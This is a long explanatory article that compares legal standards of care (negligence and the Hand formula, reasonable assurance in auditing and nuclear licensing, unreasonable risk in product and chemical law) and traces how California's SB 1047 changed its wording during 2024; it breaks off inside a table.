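# Reasonable care, reasonable assurance and unreasonable risk in frontier AI bills

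## What do negligence, reasonable care and the Learned Hand formula mean?

Frontier AI bills are proposed laws on the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators in Congress and several American states have written such bills since 2024. The bills are meant to make the companies that build these models guard against disasters, such as mass casualties or hundreds of millions of dollars of damage, so their drafters must decide how much precaution to require. The standard in California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) changed twice during 2024. The bill first required developers to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of dangerous capabilities, then to give "reasonable assurance", and finally to take "reasonable care" against "unreasonable risk". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and drafters elsewhere have since faced the same choice of words. "Reasonable care" comes from the law of negligence.

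Developers train a frontier model on much of the text on the internet, then train it further until it can write software, do research and carry out plans for a user. A model that finds security flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker, and Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), counts biological catastrophe among the technology's most salient risks. Only a handful of companies build these models, so a bill can address the risks without regulating most of the software industry.

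A legislator can define the duty of frontier AI companies in terms of outcomes, conduct or disclosure. Under a duty about outcomes, the company must make sure that a stated harm does not happen, and it is in breach if the harm happens, however careful it was. A duty about conduct requires the company to behave carefully, and a company that does so has done nothing wrong even if its model causes harm. A duty to disclose requires the company to say what precautions it takes and report what goes wrong, but it sets no level of safety and leaves others to judge what the company reports. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which Ramakrishnan describes as mandating safety frameworks and incident reporting, lean towards disclosure. Legislators also choose when the law steps in. According to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, a state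 can prescribe safety practices in advance, penalise companies that ignore them, or wait for harm and make the company pay damages.

### The elements of negligence

Even without a new bill, AI developers have a duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property. This duty comes from tort law, which lets injured people sue those who wronged them, and it applies to everyone. Ramakrishnan thinks ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly covers AI developers today.

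To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, an injury, and a causal link between the breach and the injury. For example, Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine researchers at an AI company who are testing what a new model can do and prompt it to write a sophisticated computer worm. The worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment, spreads to millions of machines and causes extensive property damage.

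The judge decides whether the company owed a duty. In California it normally did, because the state's Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care, and courts make exceptions only where public policy clearly supports them. However, the state's supreme court found no duty to guard against purely economic losses in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), which the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024) cites as authority. The owner of a wrecked server therefore has a stronger claim than a shop that lost a week's trade because its supplier was offline.

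Breach means that the company's containment fell short of reasonable care, and the jury decides this if reasonable minds could differ. For causation, the California instruction requires the negligence to have been a "substantial factor" in the harm. That may be easy to show for a worm with a known origin, but van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a person whose bank login is stolen may never learn that an AI system was involved.

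The last element, damage, limits negligence as a safety law more than the others do. Suppose the company had run the same test with the same leaky containment, and the worm had happened to stay inside. The company would have been just as careless, but nobody could have sued for damages. A statute can keep the idea of breach, drop the requirement of injury and let a public official bring the case. That would be a quite different law, even if it still used the words "reasonable care".

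### The reasonable person

The California jury instruction on breach, in Nakase Wade's *401. Basic Standard of Care*, tells jurors to decide how "a reasonably careful person" would have acted in the defendant's situation. The test is external, so a defendant who tried his best can still lose. It also takes circumstances into account. Pandya (2025), in *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care*, gives the example of a blind pedestrian, who cannot be expected to look both ways before crossing a road but may be negligent for not taking some other precaution, such as using a guide dog. An AI company would presumably be compared with a careful developer that has the same model and the same knowledge of it, and industry custom is part of the evidence.

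Reasonable people take risks, and negligence law is concerned only with unreasonable ones. Applying it therefore depends on telling the two apart. Fathom, an AI policy organisation, gives the example that driving at night is risky but usually not negligent, whereas driving far over the speed limit at night on a winding residential road probably is.

### Rules and standards

Driving is also the usual example of two ways to write a law. A speed limit is a rule, which fixes in advance what counts as a violation. "Drive carefully" is a standard, and California has a very similar one. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 700. Basic Standard of Care* (2025) tells jurors that a person "must use reasonable care in driving a vehicle". Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, and a court gives a standard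 its content afterwards. People are therefore more likely to behave as the law intends under a rule, at least if they can easily find out what it requires. But a rule fits some cases badly. A speed limit prohibits safe driving above the limit on an empty motorway and allows dangerous driving just below it in thick fog.

An AI bill can mix rules and standards, as SB 1047 did. A rule decided which models it covered (in general, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million). In the final version, a standard, reasonable care, governed what the developers of those models had to do about the risk. The argument for a standard is that nobody can yet write good rules. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that regulators know much less than the companies they regulate and may not keep up with the technology, while a court can judge each case on its merits. Fathom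 worries about leaving that judgment to courts, because non-experts settle the standard of care after the injury. A juror may have to decide which tests a company should have run ten years earlier, when the field was new and messy.

In practice, courts use rules to help apply the standard. If a defendant broke a statute meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, courts often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. But a company that complied with every regulation can still be negligent, unless the legislature has said otherwise.

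### *United States v. Carroll Towing*

The best-known attempt to define unreasonable risk comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a Second Circuit case about a barge. Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York, wrote the opinion.

In January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges moored outside her. A tug, the *Carroll*, came to take out a barge from the next pier. Two men from the tug went aboard the row of barges, adjusted the mooring lines until they were satisfied, and cast off a line that was in the way. The *Anna C*'s lines to the pier then gave way, and all six barges drifted downriver until the *Anna C* struck a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole near her bottom. She tipped over, dumped the flour and sank. Two tugs at the scene had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking. Her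 bargee, the man employed to look after her, had gone ashore at five o'clock the previous afternoon and was still away twenty-one hours later.

The men from the tug had been careless with the lines, and the companies responsible for them had to pay for that. They argued that the barge's owner, the Conners Company, should bear part of the loss because its bargee was absent. Hand went through a century of decisions on unattended vessels and found no general rule. He then explained why there could not be one. An owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away, the gravity of the injury if she does, and the burden of adequate precautions. Calling these P, L and B, he wrote that liability depends on whether

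B < P × L

that is, whether the precaution costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. P and L change with place and time: both the approach of a storm and a crowded harbour raise the danger. B was not trivial either, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison" and he has to go ashore sometimes.

Hand did not put a number on any of the three variables. The court held only that, in a harbour busy with wartime traffic where hurried work on the lines was foreseeable, it was fair to require a bargee to be aboard during the working hours of daylight unless he had an excuse, and the bargee in this case had made his up. The court left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night, when the custom of the harbour might decide the question. The Conners Company recovered in full for the damage from the collision but had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

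That split shows that the burden of a precaution should be compared only with the part of the expected loss that the precaution removes, a point the algebra leaves out. Hand defined P as the chance that the barge would break away, yet he had already found that the bargee could not have prevented it, because the men handling the lines would have ignored him. Had the bargee been aboard, he could have gone below, found the hole and called for the pumps. His presence would have reduced the loss from a breakaway, but not the chance of one.

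### The formula at the margin

Later writers make this explicit. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* reads P as the difference between the probability of injury with the precaution and without it, since few precautions bring the probability down to zero. The marginal form of the test, which allows for changes in P, in L or in both, is then

added cost of the next precaution < (P × L without it) − (P × L with it)

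On this account, reasonable care means adding precautions only as long as each one reduces expected losses by more than it costs.

Pandya uses the example of a coal-powered railway whose sparks can set fire to crops beside the track. The chance of a fire in any year is 50%, and the average fire does $200,000 of damage. The railway can fit spark arresters or electrify the line.

| Precaution | Cost per year | Chance of fire | Expected fire loss | Cost plus expected loss |
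|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 50% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Spark arresters | $35,000 | 30% | $60,000 | $95,000 |
| Electrification | $200,000 | 0% | $0 | $200,000 |

A railway is negligent if it does not install spark arresters that cost $35,000 and remove $40,000 of expected loss. It does not have to electrify, because that would cost $200,000 to remove the full expected loss of $100,000.

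The comparison has to be marginal. Suppose electrification cost $98,000. It would pass a simple test against doing nothing, because it would prevent $100,000 of expected loss. But the railway could install spark arresters for $35,000. Electrification would cost $63,000 more than that and remove only the remaining $60,000 of expected loss, so it fails the marginal test. Testing one precaution at a time can also make worthwhile precautions look too expensive. In a variant of Pandya's example, neither of two precautions is worth its cost alone, but together they cost $65,000 and save $89,500 because they work better in combination. A plaintiff can argue that the defendant should have adopted both.

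A defendant can be careful under this test and still cause harm fairly regularly. With the arresters fitted, the railway still has a 30% chance of burning someone's crops each year. When it does, the farmer recovers nothing in negligence, though the railway would have to pay under strict liability, which does not depend on fault.

A common mistake in applying the Hand formula is to leave out the probability of an accident. In *Mesman, John v. Crane Pro Services* (Posner, 2008), a worker hurt by steel falling from a crane complained that the trial judge had not given the jury the formula. His lawyers' proposed instruction compared the cost of precautions with the cost of an injury, without discounting the injury for how unlikely it was. Richard Posner, the appeals judge most associated with the formula, called this garbled. He gave the example of an accident that has a probability of 0.001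 and would cost $1 million. The expected loss is $1,000, so omitting a $500 precaution is negligent. By the same test, omitting a $5,000 precaution would not be negligent, even though $5,000 is far less than $1 million.

The burden also includes more than spending on equipment. Pandya counts forgone profit, which for an AI company would include revenue lost by delaying a release. Perry (2024) considers burdens on other people. For example, a bus driver on the way to a hospital can slow from fifty to thirty miles an hour at a cost to himself of $50, reducing the expected harm to pedestrians by $500. Those figures favor slowing down, but doing so would also make his passengers late. Perry says courts and scholars have mostly ignored such side effects of precautions, and argues for counting them.

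### The Restatement's version

The Restatement (Third) of Torts is the closest thing to an official American statement of the test. It is a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and academics. Courts often follow the Institute's Restatements but do not have to. Section 3 of the volume on physical and emotional harm, reprinted in H2O's *Breach of Duty*, defines negligence as failing to exercise "reasonable care under all the circumstances". The three primary factors it lists are the foreseeable likelihood that the conduct will result in harm, the foreseeable severity of that harm, and the burden of precautions to eliminate or reduce the risk.

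These factors correspond to P, L and B, but section 3 does not involve multiplying them. The word "primary" leaves room for other considerations, and "foreseeable" ties both likelihood and severity to what the defendant could have anticipated. Pandya explains that many courts treat reasonable care as an unspecified function of the three factors, while the Hand formula specifies the function. Hand cautioned two years after *Carroll Towing* that the quantities are hard to estimate. Jurors do not usually hear about the formula, and some scholars doubt that it explains what courts decide.

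The law holds some defendants, such as common carriers (businesses that transport the public), to a heightened standard of care. Pandya notes that in these cases courts have required some precautions that cost more than the harm they could be expected to prevent.

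## How have other laws used "reasonable assurance" and "unreasonable risk"?

Everyone owes reasonable care, but the other two phrases in SB 1047 have a history in the regulation of particular industries. Auditors and nuclear regulators had used "reasonable assurance" for decades before the first frontier AI bill, and Congress put "unreasonable risk" into several safety statutes in the 1970s. The meaning of each phrase varies from law to law, and the biggest difference is whether the cost of greater safety counts.

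### Reasonable assurance in auditing

An auditor examines a company's accounts and tells investors whether they give a fair picture. Auditors cannot be certain, because they cannot check every invoice and people who commit fraud hide it. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) supervises the auditors of listed companies. Its standard *AS 1000* (2024) requires them to obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of material misstatement, which means errors or fraud large enough to matter to an investor. The standard defines reasonable assurance as "not absolute assurance, but a high level of assurance". AS 1000 replaced a group of standards that the accountants' professional body had originally developed, and the PCAOB (2024) lists reasonable assurance among the principles those standards already covered.

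To obtain reasonable assurance, auditors must reduce audit risk (the risk of giving a clean opinion on accounts that are materially wrong) to "an appropriately low level". The standard does not give a number for that level. Auditors reduce the risk through "due professional care", which includes reasonable care and diligence, scepticism about what managers say, and gathering enough good evidence.

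Auditors take care in order to obtain reasonable assurance, but a careful auditor may still fail to obtain it. She may work for months and find that the company's records are too poor to support any conclusion. She has not been negligent, but without reasonable assurance she must decline to give an opinion or withdraw from the audit. A duty of care alone would not obviously stop her from signing with a warning about the records.

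AS 1000 does not mention the cost of gathering evidence, although "appropriately low" presumably leaves some room for judgment about when to stop. It requires the auditor to be independent of the company, whose managers remain responsible for the accounts. A developer that gives assurance about its own model is in a position closer to the managers' than to the auditor's.

### Reasonable assurance in nuclear licensing

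Nuclear regulators apply "reasonable assurance" to a physical hazard. Under its regulations, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can license a power plant to operate only if it finds reasonable assurance that the plant can run without endangering the public. The underlying statute, the Atomic Energy Act, instead requires the Commission to ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety. The protection that reasonable assurance provides therefore depends on what counts as adequate, and in the 1980s the Commission and its critics fought over whether cost could affect that.

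The dispute was over backfits, which are safety changes that the Commission orders at plants it has already licensed. A 1985 rule allowed a backfit only if it would substantially increase protection and the increase justified its cost. The Commission made an exception for changes needed to bring a plant up to the existing level of adequate protection, which it would order regardless of cost. But it intended to consider cost when deciding whether to raise that level.

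In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many cases against agencies, ruled that the Commission had to ignore cost both in deciding what adequate protection requires and in applying that standard to a particular plant. Suppose new research shows that earthquakes near a plant could be stronger than its designers assumed. Contrary to the Commission's view, the price of reinforcing the plant could not help decide whether adequate protection now included reinforcement. Once a plant was adequately safe, the Commission could order further improvements and use strict cost-benefit analysis in deciding whether to do so. The court threw out the 1985 rule because it did not clearly separate these two kinds of decision.

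The judges relied partly on the fact that the statute did not mention cost. Congress had been requiring cost-benefit analysis in other laws since 1936, so it knew how to ask for it. The judges also quoted a 1973 decision in which the Commission's predecessor refused to weigh a plant's benefits against its dangers, on the ground that a nuclear plant "is no safer because it is needed". That is a good argument if adequate protection is purely a fact about the plant, but it is less convincing if adequacy involves deciding which risks are worth accepting. The court agreed that adequate protection does not mean zero risk and left the Commission to decide which precautions it does require. It is hard to see how anyone could choose a level of risk above zero without some idea of what a lower level would involve.

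Judge Stephen Williams, who agreed with the result, called the discussion of adequate protection "extended dictum", meaning it was not needed to decide the case and so would not bind later courts. He said the two sides did not disagree about that part of the Act. But when the case returned two years later, the D.C. Circuit said it had vacated the rule over the use of cost in setting adequate protection. By then the Commission had amended the rule. According to the NRC, the 1988 version keeps economic costs out of "ensuring, defining, or redefining adequate protection", and the court upheld it.

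### Unreasonable risk in consumer product law

"Unreasonable risk" began in federal product law with almost the opposite meaning. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can issue a safety standard only if the standard is reasonably necessary to reduce or eliminate "an unreasonable risk of injury". The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, notes that the Consumer Product Safety Act does not define the phrase and that its meaning comes from the legislative history. In 1972, a House committee wrote that it expected the agency to balance the probability and gravity of harm against a rule's effect on a product's usefulness, cost and availability.

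Courts adopted this reading. In a 1977 case about bicycles, brought under a related statute, the D.C. Circuit said that "unreasonable" necessarily involves "a balancing test like that familiar in tort law". Under this test, the severity of the injury multiplied by its likelihood has to outweigh the burden the rule places on manufacturers and consumers. This is very close to the Hand formula, except that it weighs the burden of a regulation instead of the burden of a precaution.

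*Southland Mower Company v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1980) is a useful case because the agency actually did the sum. The blades of walk-behind lawn mowers were injuring about 77,000 Americans a year, and roughly 9,900 of those injuries involved the loss of a finger or toe. The CPSC wanted mowers to have shields, a warning label, and a control that would stop the blade within three seconds of the user letting go. It estimated the following:

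- The changes would add $35 to the price of a mower, or about $4.40 for each year of an eight-year life.
- An owner had about one chance in 520 each year of an injury costing $3,300, so the expected injury cost was about $6.35 a year.
- The standard would remove 83% of that, saving about $5.30 a year.

The net benefit was $0.90 per mower per year, leaving out pain and suffering. Manufacturers replied that only an eighth of the country's mowers would be replaced each year, so the first year's saving would average $0.70 per mower. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, pointed out that this compared the cost to people who bought a new mower with a benefit averaged over all mower owners, including those who had not bought one. It upheld most of the standard. A consumer advocate had objected that the agency left out pain and suffering, but the court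 did not have to decide whether to require a dollar value for it, because the standard was justified without one.

The court rejected one requirement, a CPSC test of whether a foot could reach the blade through the chute where the cut grass comes out. The agency's evidence was one injury in a non-random sample of 36, and the court said it had to show a real risk, not a speculative one. But the court did not demand injury figures for every detail. Once it accepted that feet needed shields, it also accepted a test of shield strength, because a shield that breaks offers little protection.

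The amount of evidence the court wanted depended on the severity of the injury. It said that even a very remote chance of an extremely severe injury could be an unreasonable risk, provided the rule would reduce it effectively without making the product much more expensive or less useful. Its example was an earlier case about swimming pool slides, where even a one in ten million chance of paralysis, lower than the average person's chance of being killed by lightning, could have been unreasonable. The agency lost that case because it had never tested its proposed warning signs and had not properly studied how much they would discourage people from buying slides.

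A low probability of disaster therefore does not automatically defeat a regulator's case, but the regulator still has to show that its remedy works. That has been a demanding requirement in the Fifth Circuit. In 1983 that court struck down a CPSC ban on a type of foam insulation, again for lack of substantial evidence, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Gulf South Insulation v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983).

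### Unreasonable risk in chemical law

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power to restrict chemicals that present "an unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment". The EPA used it against asbestos, a fibrous mineral that causes lung cancer and other fatal diseases. The agency began work in 1979, reviewed more than a hundred studies, and in 1989 banned almost all asbestos products in stages. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if future benefits were discounted, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

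In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit overturned the ban. It repeated the definition from the bicycle case and held that the EPA had to weigh the costs of its rule when deciding whether a risk was unreasonable. The judges also relied on other wording in the Act, under which the agency at the time had to consider the economic impact of its actions and use the "least burdensome" requirements that would protect people adequately.

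The EPA had compared a world with no further regulation to one without asbestos. The court wanted it to consider the options in between, such as warning labels or stricter workplace controls, starting with the mildest and calculating the costs and benefits of each. To justify a ban, the agency had to show that no milder option would be enough. This step-by-step comparison resembles the marginal form of the Hand test.

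The cost per life saved depended on whether the ban was assessed as a whole or product by product. On the EPA's own estimates, the whole ban would cost $2 million to $5.5 million per life saved, but most of those lives would be saved by banning asbestos in brakes and similar products. Banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives for $128 million to $227 million, or $43 million to $76 million each, and banning asbestos shingles would cost even more per life. The EPA argued that the pipe ban would save more lives after the thirteen years its analysis covered. The court refused to let the agency justify such high costs with benefits it had not counted.

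The court rejected even the ban on asbestos brakes, though it found the EPA's case there impressive. There was evidence that cars designed for asbestos brakes might stop less well with substitutes, and the agency had not studied how many people that might kill. Some of the substitutes also caused cancer. A regulator that considers only the risk it is regulating can make people less safe overall, and the court was right to insist on this, whatever one thinks of its treatment of cost.

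Rothschild (2024) writes that the Act was long considered a dead letter after the asbestos ban failed. Congress rewrote the relevant section in 2016. EDF, an environmental group, noted that the bill kept "unreasonable risk" as its safety standard. But the amended section, in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, no longer contains the "least burdensome" language and requires the EPA to decide whether a chemical presents such a risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors".

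Once the EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it must restrict the chemical enough that it no longer presents that risk. It must consider costs and benefits, as far as practicable, when choosing among restrictions. Suppose a solvent is dangerous to the workers who use it, and either protective equipment or a ban would remove the danger. The EPA can choose the equipment because it is cheaper. If only a ban would work, the expense may affect the timetable, but it does not make the risk reasonable. The Act allows limited exemptions, for example for critical uses. Under the 1976 law, a large enough cost could have kept the EPA from finding the risk unreasonable in the first place.

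"Unreasonable risk" therefore had opposite implications for cost before and after 2016, in the same section of the Act. The Act is still contested. SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026) reports that more than thirty scientists, health professionals and advocates urged the Senate in August 2026 not to weaken it. The Fifth Circuit issued another decision under the Act, *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, on September 15, and Bergeson's *The East Fork Decision* (2026) discusses its implications for the EPA's chemicals programme.

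### The Benzene case and the size of a risk

If regulators cannot use cost to decide whether a risk is unreasonable, they need another criterion, and the obvious one is the size of the risk. The best-known judicial discussion of size concerns a statute with different wording, the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which authorises workplace standards that are "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to provide safe employment. In 1978 OSHA, the agency that administers the Act, cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. Benzene causes leukaemia, and OSHA assumed that no level of exposure to a carcinogen was safe unless industry could prove otherwise, so it chose the lowest level it thought feasible.

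The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a workplace can be safe without being risk-free, and that OSHA first had to find a "significant" risk at the existing level. For example, he wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and act if regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal.

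Those numbers differ by a factor of a million, and most of the difficult cases lie between them. Benzene may have been one. An industry witness testified that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. Over a working life of 45 years, that comes to about one death per 2,000 workers. Stevens did not say whether this risk was significant, because OSHA had not made a finding either way. He also said the requirement was not "a mathematical straitjacket", and that the agency could use cautious assumptions as long as reputable scientists supported them.

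He was more definite about proof. OSHA had to show that the existing level more likely than not presented a significant risk. A one-in-a-thousand chance of death could be enough if the evidence for that figure was good, and OSHA did not have to show that any worker would probably get leukaemia.

Lower courts and agencies often cite Stevens's numbers, but only a plurality of the Court endorsed them. Justice Lewis Powell joined most of the opinion but not the part that contains them. He would also have required the costs of a standard to bear a reasonable relationship to its benefits. A year later, in a case about cotton dust, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Act did not require OSHA to balance costs against benefits, because Congress had already limited the agency to what was feasible.

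### Who decides whether cost counts

The laws also differ in what happens when the evidence is insufficient. A nuclear plant may not operate without a finding of adequate protection, whereas a lawn mower or a chemical already on the market can stay on sale until the government justifies intervening.

| Phrase | Law | Does cost count? | Who must show what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | PCAOB auditing standard | Not mentioned | The auditor must have enough evidence for a high level of confidence before giving a clean opinion |
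| Reasonable assurance of adequate protection | Atomic Energy Act and NRC licensing rules | Not for adequate protection, but it may for anything beyond that | The Commission must find adequate protection before a plant operates |
| Unreasonable risk | Consumer Product Safety Act | Yes | The CPSC must show a real risk and a remedy whose benefits are reasonably related to its costs |
| Unreasonable risk | Toxic Substances Control Act, 1976 to 2016 | Yes | The EPA must show that the risk justifies the cost and that nothing less burdensome would be adequate |
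| Unreasonable risk | Toxic Substances Control Act since 2016 | Not in finding the risk, but it does in choosing restrictions | The EPA must find that the chemical presents the risk |
| "Significant" risk | Occupational Safety and Health Act | No balancing, but the standard must be feasible | OSHA must show that a significant risk is more likely than not |

An AI bill that uses "unreasonable risk" without defining it leaves courts to decide whether costs and benefits count. A developer would cite the bicycle, mower and asbestos cases, in which judges treated balancing as part of the ordinary meaning of "unreasonable". A state attorney general could answer with the nuclear case, where the court took a safety statute's silence about cost to mean that cost was irrelevant, and with the chemical law, under which a risk has, since 2016, been able to qualify as unreasonable whatever it costs to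 remove. The developer probably has the stronger argument. The provision in the nuclear case uses the phrase "adequate protection", not "unreasonable risk", and Congress seems to have thought in 2016 that it needed express language to exclude cost. But these are federal decisions about other statutes, and a state court interpreting a state AI law would not have to follow them.

Justice William Rehnquist objected to this kind of drafting in the Benzene case. He thought Congress should have decided for itself whether to disregard possible future deaths because of the cost of preventing them, and that it had improperly passed the choice to an official and then to the courts. His view of the Constitution did not prevail, but a legislature can still make that choice in the statute, as the chemical law did in one clause.

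## What did each version of SB 1047 require of developers?

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) on February 7, 2024. Legislators amended it ten times between March and August. The Assembly passed it on August 28, and the Senate passed it on August 29. Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He then convened a working group on how to regulate frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

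The bill's three phrases overlapped for months. The April text already used "reasonable assurance" and "unreasonable risk" alongside "reasonably exclude the possibility". The amendments changed what each phrase applied to and the consequences for a developer that didn't comply. The early versions mainly concerned "hazardous capabilities", meaning a model's ability to help someone cause one of the disasters listed in the bill.

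| Version | Operative words | What they applied to | If the developer fell short | Rule on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to May | "reasonably exclude the possibility" | The model having a hazardous capability, or perhaps coming close to one | It lost an exemption and took on further duties | "Refrain" if an unreasonable risk remained |
| June 5 | "provide reasonable assurance" | The model having no hazardous capability and not coming close to one | It lost an exemption and took on further duties | "Refrain" if an unreasonable risk remained |
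| Committee text, June 18 | "reasonable assurance" | The developer's protocol keeping it from producing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | It violated the bill | Banned if there was an unreasonable risk that the model "can" cause critical harm |
| As passed, August | "take reasonable care" | Avoiding a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | It violated the bill | Banned if there was an unreasonable risk that the model "will" cause critical harm |

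### An exemption for harmless models

The March text of the bill required a developer to decide, before training a covered model, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that text, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), treats this determination as the core of the developer's obligations. To make one, the developer had to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or "may come close" to having one. The developer also had to leave a reasonable margin for safety and allow for anything people might do to the model after training, including removing its safeguards. A capability counted even if it emerged only when outside experts fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new data) to demonstrate it.

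A model that could explain how to make a dangerous virus more transmissible would fail this test even if it refused every request to do so, because someone might train it to stop refusing.

The April 8 version of SB 1047 had an easier route for less advanced models. Before training a model, a developer could compare it with a smaller one that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", or with one that already had a positive determination. The new model qualified if it would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks and have no greater general capability. The developer had to certify the basis for its conclusion under penalty of perjury, but the bill excused a good-faith mistake if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied.

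A developer that could not rule out a hazardous capability could still train its model, but it had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, follow official guidance and industry best practice, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability, or that its safeguards would be enough to prevent critical harms. After training, the developer had to test whether the model now qualified. If it did not, the developer needed reasonable safeguards before releasing it. The developer also had to refrain from training or releasing a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

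"Reasonably exclude the possibility" was the strictest of the three phrases, but it was mainly a condition for an exemption, so a developer that could not meet it had not broken the law.

A coalition of opponents led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained of a "perpetual catch-22", in which a developer had to test a model before making the determination but could not train the model until it had made one. The Senate Judiciary Committee replied that developers only had to determine *whether* they could make the determination, and expected that most would find they could not. The committee was right about the text, but it shared opponents' concern that the word "reasonable" appeared in so many of the bill's definitions and duties that people might struggle to interpret them.

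On April 16 the California Legislature renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and changed "shall" to "may", so that a developer could skip the determination and accept the full duties. The test for the exemption stayed the same.

### Reasonable assurance

The California Legislature relaxed the test on June 5. A developer now had to "provide reasonable assurance" that its model did not have a hazardous capability and "will not come close" to having one. The Legislature also added a definition under which reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

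Suppose biologists spend months trying to get dangerous help from a model and fail. New prompting techniques have often revealed abilities that earlier tests missed, so the developer could hardly exclude the possibility that this would happen again. The developer might still be able to give reasonable assurance, particularly if the model had fallen far short of providing dangerous help in the tests.

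The definition capped the confidence a developer needed but, unlike the auditors' "high level of assurance", set no minimum. A court could have borrowed the auditors' meaning, and the word "assurance" suggests more than a bare likelihood. But a developer could not tell from SB 1047's definition whether being 80% sure was enough.

The bill was more specific about what a developer had to take into account. Under the June 5 text, a claim to the exemption was unreasonable if the developer overlooked reasonably foreseeable risks or weaknesses in its tests that led it to the wrong conclusion. A risk counted as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), or the state's proposed Frontier Model Division had identified it before the release. A developer therefore had to keep track of the risks others in the field were finding.

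The June version narrowed the bill's scope. The April version had covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models that could be expected to perform as well as those. The June version dropped the performance test and added a requirement that the computing power cost more than $100 million. It also relaxed the protocol for models without an exemption, so that safeguards had to be sufficient to prevent an "unreasonable risk" of critical harms rather than the harms themselves.

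### The Assembly committee's rewrite

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered the bill on June 18 and proposed rewriting most of its safety provisions. In its analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the committee called for abolishing the exemption. It agreed with the Chamber of Commerce that asking developers about a model that did not yet exist was confusing. It also thought a bill that treated models above a certain size as inherently risky should not exempt some of them completely. Under its proposal, every developer of a covered model would need a protocol and a risk assessment.

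This made "reasonable assurance", previously one way out of the full duties, a requirement for every developer. Each developer's protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that a developer complying with it would not produce a model that "poses an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm". The developer also had to identify tests sufficient to give the same assurance about the finished model.

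The clause set two standards. "Unreasonable risk" limited how dangerous a model could be, and "reasonable assurance" set how confident the developer had to be that its model was within that limit. For example, suppose a one-in-a-million annual chance of critical harm was acceptable and a one-in-a-thousand chance was not. If the evidence fitted both figures about equally well, the developer could not give reasonable assurance, even if it had tested the model as well as anyone could.

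The exemption had depended on what a model could do once someone had removed its safeguards, but the new test depended on the risk the model posed, which safeguards could reduce. The virus model that always refuses could now pass if its refusals were hard to defeat and the developer kept control of the model.

The committee also changed the rule on release so that a developer "shall not" use a covered model commercially or publicly, or release it, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model "can cause or enable a critical harm". It worried that the earlier word, "refrain", might only require a developer to try its best not to release a dangerous model, because Merriam-Webster's dictionary connects the word with resisting a passing impulse. That reading seems strained, since an order to refrain from doing something is normally an order not to do it, and the Senate Judiciary Committee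 had described the same clause as a prohibition. The committee also replaced the instruction to refrain from *training* a model with an unreasonable risk with a duty to take "other reasonable measures" to keep models from posing such risks.

### Reasonable care

Wiener announced further amendments on August 15, after talks with industry, academics and open-source developers. The final text dropped "reasonable assurance" and its definition, and required developers to "take reasonable care". It did not define "reasonable care" or "unreasonable risk".

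Section 22603 of the California Legislature's final text contains the main safety duties. Subdivision (a) applies before training, and subdivisions (b) and (c) apply before a developer releases a model or uses it for anything other than training it, evaluating it or complying with the law. Subdivisions (b) and (c) would therefore cover a company that used an unreleased model to write the company's own software.

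| Clause | What the developer had to do | What the clause judges |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(3) | Write and implement a protocol that, if carried out successfully, would meet its duty of reasonable care to avoid producing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Conduct |
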